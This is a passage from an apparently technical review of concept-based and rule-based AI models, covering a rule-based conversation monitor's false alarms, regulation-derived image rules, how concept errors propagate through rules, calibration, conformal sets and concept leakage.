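The election rule is supposed to catch propaganda. Its "create content" condition covers posts, articles and reports, and its "electoral politics" condition covers any mention of elections, parties, candidates or partisan views. A neutral article on how officials count postal votes meets both. The rule for racist content avoids this problem because it also requires a threat or hate speech, but the election rule has no third condition to separate propaganda from reporting.

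One of the paper's comparisons supports this reading. When GPT-4 classified the same conversations using the definitions behind the rules, it flagged 85 percent of the propaganda but also 30 percent of the harmless election dialogues. Without the definitions, it flagged 66 percent of the propaganda and none of the harmless dialogues.

GAVEL itself flagged only about 1 percent of those harmless dialogues. GPT-4 may have applied the definitions too loosely, or GAVEL's classifier may respond to something narrower than "create content" as defined. In the second case, an error in the concept would be compensating for an error in the rule. This would help accuracy but make the system less transparent, because a reader who applied the written rule by hand would expect far more alarms than the system raises. If an engineer then made the classifier match the definition more closely, the monitor could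 raise more false alarms.

Adding a third condition to the rule would require a new concept. The closest existing one, "conspiratorial", covers misinformation and secret plots, but a one-sided campaign leaflet need not contain either. The operator would have to define the new concept, collect texts for it and retrain the concept classifier. GAVEL's users can change policy without retraining only if the new policy uses concepts the classifier has already been trained to detect. Someone would also have to decide whether a candidate's own leaflet counts as propaganda. If the operator wants to ban all election content, the rule is fine and only its label is wrong.

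Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that having to specify violations explicitly is a strength. The election rule partly supports them, because a reader can spot its flaw in a minute, while a classifier trained on examples of propaganda could have the same flaw without anyone noticing.

### When one mention counts for the whole conversation

Whether a rule fires also depends on how long a concept counts as present. GAVEL marks a concept as present if it has appeared anywhere in a window of recent tokens, and in most of the experiments that window is the entire conversation. A rule can therefore fire on concepts from separate, unrelated parts of a conversation. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a gangster threatens a shopkeeper, and an hour later asks which expenses are tax-deductible, the tax scam rule fires if the classifier detects both concepts correctly.

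Once a concept is detected, it stays detected for the rest of the conversation. None of the nine rules contains "not", so a rule that becomes true can't become false again, and false detections accumulate. The classifier works on segments of five tokens. Even if it falsely detected a concept in only 0.1 percent of segments, a conversation of 10,000 tokens would have an 86 percent chance of at least one false detection, assuming independent errors. The test conversations had only 7 to 18 exchanges, so they provide little evidence about an assistant that someone uses all day.

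A shorter window would help, but it would miss some of the misuse the monitor is meant to catch. In a romance scam, for instance, the emotional attachment may come long before the request for money. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that shorter or adaptive windows may suit some behaviours better. An automaton could also require the threat to follow the tax demand within a few sentences, but people would then have a longer rule to read.

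### Rules taken from regulations

A rule that comes from a written regulation is easier to check, because a reader can compare the two. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARDEN, which judges whether an image shows a violation of food safety, building, social media or advertising rules. A language model, rather than a person, writes its rule layer by breaking each regulation down into simple propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not". A verifier, which is also a language model, scores the result and sends it back for improvement. Vision tools and a vision-language model then judge the propositions for each image.

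The resulting rules are quite readable. One branch of the rule for New York's requirement to keep exit routes clear flags a violation if an object is an obstruction, is inside the corridor and is not a permitted projection. The paper's example is a window air conditioner.

GUARDEN reached an average F1 score of 78.7 out of 100 across the four areas, compared with 51.9 for the same vision-language model given the text of the regulations. The images are AI-generated, so they are a weaker test than real inspections, but the comparison suggests that writing out the logic can improve accuracy as well as readability.

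The quality of the rules strongly affected the results. When the researchers removed the verifier but kept the same vision tools, the score for advertising fell from 74.9 to 45.1. They also examined the faulty rules in advertising, where compilation went wrong most often. In 86 percent of cases, the problem was an ambiguous proposition containing a word such as "large" or "many". Such a rule is readable, but two readers or two vision models could apply it differently.

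Among the remaining errors, just over half were missing conditions. Adding one condition to each of three rules had a dramatic effect:

| Advertising rule | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Irresponsible drinking | 30.8 | 97.3 |
| Serious or widespread offence | 4.3 | 93.0 |
| Undisclosed advertising | 1.3 | 100.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that errors in explicit rules are easy to locate and repair, which seems right for these three. But a panel of three language models found the omissions, so the experiment doesn't show that a human reader would have noticed them. A missing condition is harder to see than a wrong one, and a rule that scores 1.3 may look as tidy as one that scores 100.

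GUARDEN also gives the clearest example of changing policy without retraining. Before October 2022, the British advertising code banned gambling advertisements that appealed more to children than to adults. The revised code bans any strong appeal to children, whatever the appeal to adults, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit it. After the researchers recompiled the rule, the system's verdict on a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot changed from allowed to prohibited, which matched the regulator's rulings.

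This worked because a vision-language model accepts new concepts described in words, whereas GAVEL's classifier is limited to the concepts in its training data. But it is a single case. The new rule also relies on a new concept, "strong appeal to children", whose accuracy someone would still have to measure on labelled advertisements. The exception is difficult to judge from an image, because the image looks the same if the advertiser limits the appeal by showing the advertisement only to adults. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARDEN can cover only what the written rule covers.

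### Rules that accompany a decision

A rule can also be readable and roughly correct without determining the decision. Haufe and Stolzenburg (2026), in *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks*, describe a system for a German university's purchasing process, which must distinguish valid offers from other PDFs, such as invoices. A language model scores eight concepts, including a clear title, an offer number and payment terms, and saves the passages that support each score. An official could point to those passages in a legal dispute. This supports premise 2, because the reader can check a concept's score against the document.

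The researchers wrote six rules by hand. One is that a clear validity period and payment terms together imply a valid offer. However, the decision comes from a separate base score, which uses fuzzy logic to combine the evidence for and against an offer. Training sets the weights of some concepts and the threshold for acceptance. The system calculates how well the six rules agree with the base score and reports those values in the explanation.

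An auditor could easily misread them. In fuzzy logic, as in ordinary logic, an implication is true whenever its condition is false. If a document has no validity period, the rule above gets the maximum value of 1, whether the system accepts or rejects the document. An auditor who saw "1.0" next to the rule might think the rule was the reason the system accepted an offer, even though the offer doesn't meet the rule's condition.

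Two of the rules can also contradict each other. Under one, any typical feature of an offer, including payment terms, implies a valid offer. Under the other, strong signs of a different kind of document imply that the offer is not valid. An invoice with payment terms meets both conditions. If both conditions have the value 1 and the base score is 0.2, Łukasiewicz logic gives the first rule a value of 0.2 and the second 0.8. No base score can fully satisfy both. A reader can find this conflict from the rules alone, but it doesn't affect the decision, because the decision isn't made by the rules.

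The best version of the pipeline reached an F1 score of 0.874, compared with 0.899 for a system that learned its concepts directly from the text and 0.884 for a larger language model that made the decision by itself. With only 200 documents, these differences are too small to rank the methods. Haufe and Stolzenburg present interpretability as the pipeline's main advantage, but they didn't test whether officials understood the explanations.

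One of the two researchers labelled all the documents, partly in consultation with university staff. The labels and the rules come from the same small team, so a high score shows that the system reproduces the team's idea of a valid offer, which might differ from a court's. The labels also cover only the final decision, so the F1 score doesn't measure how often the system got the eight concepts right.

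### Concepts in a safety case

Carmakers face a stricter version of the same problem. Industry standards require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) builds part of a safety case around a concept bottleneck model that recognises German traffic signs. In its scenario, the car hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign.

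Named concepts let developers write more detailed requirements. They can require that the system detect roadwork signs and also set a minimum detection rate for each of the sign's features, which are a white background, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction symbol. In this example, the second step, from concepts to sign type, is a small neural network. The hand-written rules, such as the rule that every sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, serve only as checks while the system is running.

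The concept labels also help to locate faults. The results for 12,630 test signs were:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign identified correctly | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign identified incorrectly | 0 | 285 |

Every misidentified sign had at least one concept error, so an engineer would know to improve perception and leave the second step unchanged. This is probably the best evidence for any of the four benefits. The diagnosis requires the correct concept values, though, which are available for test images but not on the road. For the 57 signs in the top right cell, the model gave the right answer from partly wrong concepts.

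On the road, the car has only the hand-written checks, and these are incomplete. The best concept model got only one roadwork sign wrong. It correctly detected the white background, red border and triangular shape but missed the construction symbol, so it identified the sign as "yield". Those concepts pass every check because they describe a valid yield sign. The model has only one concept for triangles, although yield signs point down and roadwork signs point up. With separate concepts for the two directions, a further rule could have flagged an upward triangle without a symbol.

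The bottleneck also reduced average accuracy over 50 training runs to 97.34 percent, compared with 99.06 percent for an ordinary network, which is nearly three times as many errors. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that better training could narrow the gap, but they concede that the concept classifier is still a black box. A safety engineer can read the requirement that the system detect construction symbols, but has to rely on test results to judge whether the classifier meets it.

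## How concept errors pass through rules

In the traffic-sign test, the model got at least one concept wrong on 342 signs but still identified 57 of them, or one in six, correctly. Under other rules, the share of concept errors that leave the decision unchanged can range from almost none to almost all, depending mainly on the form of the rule and on whether errors occur singly or in groups.

### The same errors under different rules

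If a classifier gets each concept wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and a rule uses m concepts, the chance that all m values are right is (1 − e)ᵐ. With e = 0.05 and m = 7, this is about 0.70. A rule that needs every value to be right, such as one that reads seven binary digits as a number, gives the right answer with this same probability.

A *parity* rule answers "yes" if an odd number of the concepts are true. One wrong value flips the answer and a second flips it back, so the decision is right whenever the number of errors is even. If the chance of a right answer is r before the rule takes in another concept, it is r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e afterwards. Each concept therefore shrinks the distance between r and one half by a factor of 1 − 2e. Starting from r = 1, this gives

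P(parity correct) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵐ) / 2

If a rule checks whether an odd number of concepts are true, a single concept error flips its output. With seven concepts, each independently wrong 5 percent of the time, the output is correct with probability 0.74. The probability that all seven concepts are correct is 0.70, and the other 0.04 comes from cases in which errors cancel out. With 20 concepts, the probability of a correct output drops to 0.56, which is little better than a coin flip.

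With other rules, concept errors make the output wrong much less often, but only for some inputs. In every row of this table, all seven values are right 70 percent of the time.

| Rule over seven concepts | Concepts actually present | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Any number | 74% |
| At least one present ("or") | None | 70% |
| At least one present ("or") | One | 96% |
| At least one present ("or") | Two | 99.8% |
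| At least four present | Four | 84% |
| At least four present | Seven | 99.98% |

The stop rule is an "or" of two concepts. With the same error rate, an image that shows a pedestrian and no red light leads to "stop" 95.25 percent of the time. In 5 percent of such images, the decision is right even though at least one of the two values is wrong. Usually the classifier has found the pedestrian but also reported a red light that isn't there. Occasionally it has missed the pedestrian, and the car stops only because of the false red light. If the image shows both hazards, the decision is right 99.75 percent of the time, including 9.5 percent of the time when one value is wrong. On an empty road with no red light, a false detection of either hazard stops the car, so every concept error leads to a wrong decision.

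An engineer who looks for errors by studying wrong decisions will therefore find different errors depending on the test images. A test set of busy junctions would reveal almost no false detections, since the car should stop there anyway. Editing the rule can also expose hidden errors. If a new rule lets the car turn right after stopping at a red light, but never while a pedestrian is crossing, the car's decision depends on which of the two the classifier detects.

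Training only on final labels may not remove such errors. In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) prove that when several combinations of concepts fit the same answer, a flexible enough network can minimise its decision errors without minimising its concept errors.

### Errors that come in groups

In practice, concept errors are often far from independent. The independently trained bird model of Koh and colleagues got 3.4 percent of its concept values wrong. If those errors were independent, all 112 values would be right for only 0.966¹¹², or 2 percent, of photographs. Yet the model classified the species correctly in 76 percent of photographs.

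In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured exact-match concept accuracy, the figure missing here, for a standard bottleneck model on three datasets. The fourth column shows what that accuracy would be if concept errors were independent.

| Dataset | Concepts | Per-concept accuracy | Exact match if independent | Exact match, measured | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
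| Birds | 112 | 96.4% | 2% | 36.4% | 75.9% |
| Animals | 85 | 97.9% | 16% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 8 | 83.7% | 24% | 38.1% | 24.6% |

For the birds, the rise from 2 to 36 percent comes from errors clustering in the same photographs. All photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can get the whole record right. If it mistakes the bird for another species, it tends to get wrong every attribute on which the two species differ. Photographs have four wrong values on average, but all the errors fall on 64 percent of them, which average between six and seven errors each.

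The usual network design probably adds to the clustering, because it computes all the concept scores from the same internal values. Saralajew and colleagues found that the larger these values are overall, the more concepts receive extreme scores together (a correlation of 0.58).

The rise from 36 to 76 percent comes from the second step. Most species differ from each other in several attributes, so the right one can still get the highest score when a few attributes are wrong. At least 39.5 percent of photographs must have been matched to the right species despite at least one wrong attribute, which is more than half of the correct identifications. A hand-written rule that required a perfect match on all 112 attributes would identify only about 36 percent of the birds. A rule that picked the species with the most matching attributes would probably do much better, though its readers would have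 to accept records that don't fully match the chosen species.

Xu and colleagues' own model scores combinations of concepts and species instead of one concept at a time. It raised exact-match accuracy on the birds to 71.3 percent, while per-concept accuracy rose by less than one point, to 97.3 percent. Per-concept accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many records a reader can trust. However, the model also scores each species directly from the image, so it isn't a strict bottleneck.

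### Rare concepts

Suppose 1 in 100 images shows a cyclist. A classifier detects 95 percent of the cyclists and correctly reports no cyclist in 95 percent of the other images. Among 10,000 images, it finds 95 of the 100 cyclists and wrongly reports a cyclist in 495 other images. Only 95 of its 590 reports, or 16 percent, are correct. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent, but a classifier that never reported a cyclist would score 99 percent.

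A recorded "no cyclist" is therefore more reliable than a recorded "cyclist". The classifier is right in 9,405 of the 9,410 cases where it reports no cyclist, but its reports of a cyclist are usually wrong. Those are exactly the reports that trigger a rule about cyclists. For even half of them to be true, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to just under 1 percent.

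A rule can reduce or increase false alarms, depending on how it combines concepts. Suppose the system has a second concept, "bicycle", which is present exactly when a cyclist is, and the classifier detects it with the same error rates. A rule that requires both concepts is right 78 percent of the time when it fires, but it misses nearly 10 percent of cyclists instead of 5. A rule that accepts either concept is right only 9 percent of the time when it fires. These figures assume that the errors in detecting the two concepts are independent. If the same object, such as a parked motorbike, sets off both detections, requiring the second concept prevents almost no false alarms.

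Base rates can also change between training and use. Designers often train on a balanced set, where half the images show the concept. In such a set, 95 percent of this classifier's reports would be true. On the road, where only 1 percent of images show a cyclist, 16 percent of its reports are true, even though it is no worse at telling cyclists from other things. A designer who knows the new base rate can correct for the change by multiplying the odds from the balanced set, 19 to 1, by the new base odds, 1 to 99. This gives odds of about 0.19 to 1, or 16 percent.

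### Exact rules over a vision-language model's concepts

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) tests how much exact rules help when a general-purpose vision-language model classifies the concepts. Its system, VLC, shows the model five worked examples and asks it, for instance, which digits an image contains. A program turns the written reply into true-or-false values, and a compiled circuit applies the rule to them.

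The three tasks were adding two handwritten numbers, finding the parity of a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The training images contained three-digit numbers, three binary digits or three objects, and the test images went up to seven digits or objects. The rule stays the same, so a system that has learned it should also handle the longer inputs.

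The researchers compared VLC with the vision-language model answering by itself, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on images and answers from the three-object task. They also tested two systems that divide the work differently. In Prism, a vision-language model describes the image and a language model does the reasoning. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls on other models. The table shows task accuracy, in percent, on images with seven digits or objects, using InternVL3.5-8B.

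| System | Addition | Parity | Shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 50.5 | 51.9 |
| Model alone, fine-tuned | 13.5 | 53.6 | 97.7 |
| Prism | 39.9 | 51.1 | 57.4 |
| ViperGPT | 0.6 | 25.9 | 94.3 |
| VLC | 78.7 | 87.4 | 98.0 |

With three digits, the fine-tuned model scored 99.9 percent on parity and VLC scored 95.9 percent. With seven, the fine-tuned model was barely better than guessing, so it had evidently learned something that worked for three digits without learning parity.

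The advantage of explicit rules varied by task and model. On shapes and colours, fine-tuning did just as well with this model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLC scored 92.2 percent on that task, compared with 57.8 percent for the fine-tuned model, but VLC scored only 60.3 percent on parity because Qwen often misread the digits. Larger Qwen models recognised digits and objects better, but they were no better at working out parity by themselves, and their accuracy on five digits stayed around 50 percent.

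Changes in appearance also caused errors. With the Qwen model fine-tuned to recognise concepts, VLC got every three-object image right on the shape-and-colour task. Its accuracy fell to 80.6 percent when the objects had shapes that were absent from training, even though the rule was the same.

### Why exact-match accuracy is a floor

If the rule is correct, a record with no errors always leads to the right decision. The images with perfect records are therefore a subset of the images with right decisions, and task accuracy can't be lower than exact-match accuracy. If R is exact-match accuracy and h is the share of flawed records that still lead to the right decision, then

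task accuracy = R + (1 − R) × h

Chen and colleagues report both accuracies for the Qwen model before fine-tuning, from which h follows. These are the results for seven digits or objects:

| Task | Exact match (R) | Task accuracy | Flawed records with the right decision (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Parity | 48.8% | 60.3% | 23% |
| Shape and colour | 62.4% | 92.2% | 79% |

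On the addition task, one misread digit changes the sum, so people could find nearly every flawed record by checking the answers. On the shape-and-colour task, a single mismatched pair makes the answer "no", so errors on other objects rarely change it. VLC looks far more accurate on this task, but almost a third of its right answers come with an incorrect list of objects.

The parity result agrees well with the formula for independent errors. An exact-match accuracy of 48.8 percent over seven digits implies an error rate of 9.8 percent per digit, and at that rate the formula predicts a parity accuracy of 61 percent. After fine-tuning for recognition, exact match rose to 74.9 percent and parity accuracy to 83.8 percent, above the predicted 78 percent, so errors must have cancelled out more often than independent errors would. Reading two neighbouring digits in the wrong order would have that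 effect.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started from the correct concept values, flipped each with a fixed probability, and passed the result to the circuit. With no flips, task accuracy was 100 percent. As flips became more frequent, exact-match and task accuracy fell together, but task accuracy never dropped below exact-match accuracy, so the circuit added no errors of its own. The experiment is a poor guide to how much accuracy a real system would lose because it flips concepts independently, while the bird data suggest that real errors cluster.

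The floor is guaranteed only if the rule is right for every input. In VLC's tests it was, because the same rules produced the correct answers. A learned second step may not be. In Xu and colleagues' results for celebrity faces, exact-match accuracy was 38.1 percent and task accuracy only 24.6 percent, so the model must have given wrong answers even for some records in which every concept was correct. Rules written by a language model can also be wrong. When Chen and colleagues asked one to turn descriptions of driving rules into logic, its formulas agreed with the correct rules on only 50.7 percent of concept combinations.

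They also tested VLC on those driving rules, using computer-generated dashcam images from SDD-OIA. The system has to determine whether each of 21 concepts, such as a green light or a stop sign, is present, and then decide whether it is safe to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. A decision counts as correct only if all four of these answers are correct. Before fine-tuning, the vision-language model got no record entirely right. Afterwards, exact-match accuracy was 37.3 percent on ordinary test images and 31.9 percent on images with combinations of actions that were missing from training.

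VLC then had the highest task accuracy of all the systems, but more than 60 percent of its records contained at least one false value. Even a classifier with a per-concept accuracy of 95.4 percent would produce that error rate if its errors were independent.

### Calibrated scores

VLC's records don't show which values are doubtful, because the model's written reply contains no probabilities. A system that keeps the concept scores can show a reader which values to check, provided the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of concepts scored 0.8 are present.

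Calibration seems achievable for single concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports an average gap of 2.4 percentage points between scores and observed frequencies for a standard bottleneck model with hard concepts on the bird data. Debole and colleagues reported a far worse figure on the same data, so the result evidently depends on how the model is trained and how the error is calculated. A designer would therefore need to measure calibration for their own system.

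The probability of a decision can be wrong even when each concept is perfectly calibrated, because weighted model counting treats the concepts as independent. If a red shape is equally likely to be a traffic light or a pedestrian's coat, and the rules require stopping for either, the computed probability of "stop" is 0.75, although the true probability is 1.

The count can also be too high, which is dangerous for some rules. If a smear on the lens makes it uncertain whether the camera sees a pedestrian under a red light or nothing, the pedestrian and red-light scores might both be 0.8. The count treats them as independent and comes to 0.96, but the true probability of a hazard is only 0.8. For the stop rule, this only causes an unnecessary stop. It would be worse for a rule that released the brakes whenever at least one of two sensors reported a clear road.

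Park's results show how badly independence can fit. For the standard model, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct complete record was 16.63 on the birds. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 17 million. Park's alternative assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts, and treats the concepts as independent only within a class. The probability of a record c for an image x is

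P(c | x) = Σ πₖ(x) × Πⱼ P(cⱼ | class k, x)

where πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to class k. For the red shape, one class would be "light, no pedestrian" and the other "pedestrian, no light", each with probability 0.5. Applying the stop rule within each class and averaging then gives the correct answer of 1.

On the birds, the negative logarithm fell from 16.63 to 1.21, which corresponds to a typical probability of 30 percent. The calibration gap for single concepts also fell, from 2.4 to 1.1 points, and species accuracy rose from 67.3 to 72.4 percent. The gain in likelihood is probably unusually large here because birds of the same species share labels, and hidden classes capture this kind of pattern well. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, the negative logarithm fell from 49.4 to 33.2.

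### Declining to decide

A system with reliable probabilities can also withhold uncertain answers. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, add a layer that outputs a decision only if its probability is above 1 − τ, where the designer chooses τ, and otherwise passes the case to a person. They show that if the decision probabilities are calibrated, at least a share 1 − τ of the system's answers will be correct. With τ = 0.1, every answer has a probability above 90 percent, so at least 90 percent of them are correct on average. Withholding answers lowers coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer.

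Like weighted model counting, their method calculates the probability of a decision by summing over all combinations of concepts, and it makes the same independence assumption. The smeared lens therefore causes a problem here too. The system answers because it calculates a probability of 0.96, but it should have abstained because the true probability is 0.8. The guarantee applies only to the probability of the final decision, and calibrating each concept score separately isn't enough to secure it.

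When the system abstains, it can ask a person to confirm a concept instead of making the whole decision. Joren and colleagues choose the concept with the largest expected effect, calculated as

gain = q(1 − q) × (decision probability if present − decision probability if absent)²

where q is the concept's score. With scores of 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.5 for red light, the stop rule gives 0.8, so a system with τ = 0.1 abstains. Confirming the pedestrian has a gain of 0.24 × 0.5² = 0.06, and confirming the red light has a gain of 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04. The system asks about the pedestrian first, although its score for the red light is less certain. If there is a pedestrian, the decision is settled. It never asks about the green light, which has a gain of zero.

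This saves the reviewer's time, but it does nothing about errors that leave the decision unchanged. For the red shape that is either a light or a coat, a system with a good safeguard would correctly stop without asking anyone, but the reason it recorded would be a guess. A designer could make the system abstain on doubtful concepts instead. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) describes a model of this kind, but when it is uncertain about its concepts, it uses an answer that the concept network predicts directly, which leaves no rule to inspect.

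### Sets of possible records

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees a minimum rate at which the set contains the right one. The designer collects labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on and scores each by how surprising the correct answer was to the network, for instance by its negative log probability. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than a cut-off. With 99 examples and a target of 90 percent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of the examples' scores. The set will contain the right answer at least 90 percent of the time, provided the new images come from the same source as the examples. The model's probabilities needn't be calibrated, although bad ones make the sets larger.

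A system with concepts and rules needs a set of decisions and a set of records, and the two can contradict each other. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) solves this with COCOCO, a method that uses the rules to remove every decision that no remaining record supports and every record that leads to none of the remaining decisions. For example, the record set for a dashcam image might contain "red light, no pedestrian" and "no red light, no pedestrian", while the decision set contains only "stop". The second record leads to "go", so COCOCO removes it. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one round of pruning is always enough.

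If the decision set wrongly omits "go" in this example, pruning may also remove the correct record. With miss rates of at most α for decisions and β for records, the pruned set contains the correct record with probability at least 1 − α − β. For two 90 percent sets, that is at least 80 percent.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the method on DeepProbLog models trained with concept labels. The table compares the model's single best guess with the pruned sets, which started from 90 percent targets.

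| Dataset | Best guess: record right | Best guess: decision right | Records in the set | Set contains the right record | Decisions in the set | Set contains the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 47% | 72% | 2.9 | 83% | 1.6 | 88% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 58% | 53.5 | 83% | 2.3 | 87% |
| Animals and vehicles | 43% | 80% | 5.9 | 84% | 1.2 | 89% |

The x-ray rule counts how many symptoms are present, so if the model misses one symptom and wrongly reports another, the count is still right. That helps explain why the model's decisions were right so much more often than its records. A doctor could compare three candidate records, and they are far more informative than a single record that is wrong more than half the time. Fifty-three candidate records for a restaurant review are too many to be much use.

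An earlier method that pruned only the decisions kept an average of 5.3 records for the x-rays and included the right one 91 percent of the time. COCOCO's shorter lists include the right record eight percentage points less often, but every record on them leads to one of the listed decisions. The earlier method's consistency was 55 percent.

The designer can also limit the size of the sets and use the method to calculate the guarantee. With at most two decisions and five records per x-ray, the sets contained the right decision 91 percent of the time and the right record 89 percent of the time. The guaranteed averages were lower, at 82 and 77 percent.

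The guarantee for decisions is weaker when the rules are incomplete. In the dataset of animals and vehicles, the concepts don't distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks. Bortolotti and colleagues calculate that the guarantee then falls to 62 percent, though the measured figure was 89 percent.

All of these guarantees are averages over many inputs. A set that contains the right record 83 percent of the time overall might contain it for nearly every clear image but only half of the blurred ones, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee no longer applies if conditions change after calibration. The method also has to work through combinations of concepts, which grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues name BDD-OIA, the driving task that the stop rule comes from, as a case where this becomes a computational bottleneck.

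## When concept values carry more than their names say

A concept value can be correct and still give the second step information that the concept's name doesn't convey. Suppose the driving system has only its original three concepts, and some training images show a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The right decision for those images is "go", but none of the three concepts covers the officer. If the concept classifier and a learned second step train together, the classifier may learn to output a red-light score of 0.64 for ordinary red lights and 0.61 for red lights with an officer. The second step can then learn to stop the car only when the score is above 0.625.

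Concept accuracy is perfect in this example, because both scores round to "true" and both images show a red light. Every decision is also correct. But the record for the second image shows a red light and the decision to go, and nobody could tell from it that an officer was there. Like the red-light score that responds to brake lights, this is an example of *leakage*, where concept values carry information about the answer beyond what their names convey.

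The extra information can be unrelated to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team.

### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee x-rays used by Koh and colleagues, but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. One concept gives fairly little information about how severe the arthritis is, so these models should have done much worse than models with all ten. The table shows the error in the severity grade, and its first column gives the range over the ten concepts.

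| Source of the concept values | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single number labelled as one concept did almost as well as all ten, so it must have carried a good deal of information about the grade itself. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

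They considered sequential training similar to using the true values, but it did better than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Some of that gain could come from finer detail about the concept itself, such as the exact size of a bone spur. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ruled out that explanation in a different test. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a classifier on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second step trained afterwards on the classifier's scores still got 69 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

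The classifier's scores reflect how far each image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", and that distance depends on the general shape of the digit. For example, a nine probably looks slightly more like a four than a zero does. The second step learned to use these small differences, even though nobody had trained the classifier to pass on whether a digit was odd or even.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested an incomplete concept list. The task was to predict whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the list covered only two of them. If those two have the same sign, the answer is settled. Otherwise it depends on the third, so the two signs alone allow at most 75 percent accuracy. Jointly trained models scored above 90 percent when the concept loss had a low weight. Adding an unlabelled third unit to absorb the missing concept didn't help much. The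 unit didn't reliably learn that concept, and the other two still carried information about each other.

### Thresholding and side channels

Rounding the concept scores to true or false removes most of this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used tasks in which the concepts had no bearing on the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while rounding them brought it down to about 50 percent, as expected when the concepts are irrelevant. The paper also tested running the classifier several times with random parts switched off, to preserve some of its uncertainty. Averaging the rounded scores from these runs worked, but averaging the raw scores let leakage back in.

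A learned second step can still extract a lot of information from hard concepts if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with random, meaningless divisions of the image space. With 100 of these, a second step classified digits as odd or even with 78 percent accuracy using hard values and 92 percent using soft ones. High accuracy with a long concept list is therefore weak evidence that the concepts explain the answer.

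Hard concepts also lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) summarises two additions that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2022 to recover some of the lost accuracy. The first is a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed hard values that the second step can also use. The second is a classifier that predicts the concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. The side channel at least keeps the unnamed information in a known place. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), it improves accuracy but makes the model harder for people to interpret and correct.

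### Measuring leakage

The early tests showed that leakage exists but gave no general way to measure it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores, using entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y before anything else is known. The mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces it. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and estimated value ĉᵢ, the *concepts-task leakage* is

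CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

A leakage of 0 means the estimate carries no more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the example with the officer, suppose half of the images show a red light, half of those also show an officer, and there are no pedestrians. The car should stop in a quarter of the images, so the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a red light provides 0.31 bits. The leaky estimate determines the answer, so it provides all 0.81 bits, and the leakage is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or 0.62.

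*Interconcept leakage* is the corresponding excess for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It is above zero if, for instance, the pedestrian score reveals more about the red-light score than real pedestrians reveal about real red lights.

Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When they replaced the estimated concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy didn't change and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores were clearly higher for the model whose accuracy fell. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

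The scores require true concept labels, however, and CTL examines one concept at a time, so it would miss information that appears only when scores are combined.

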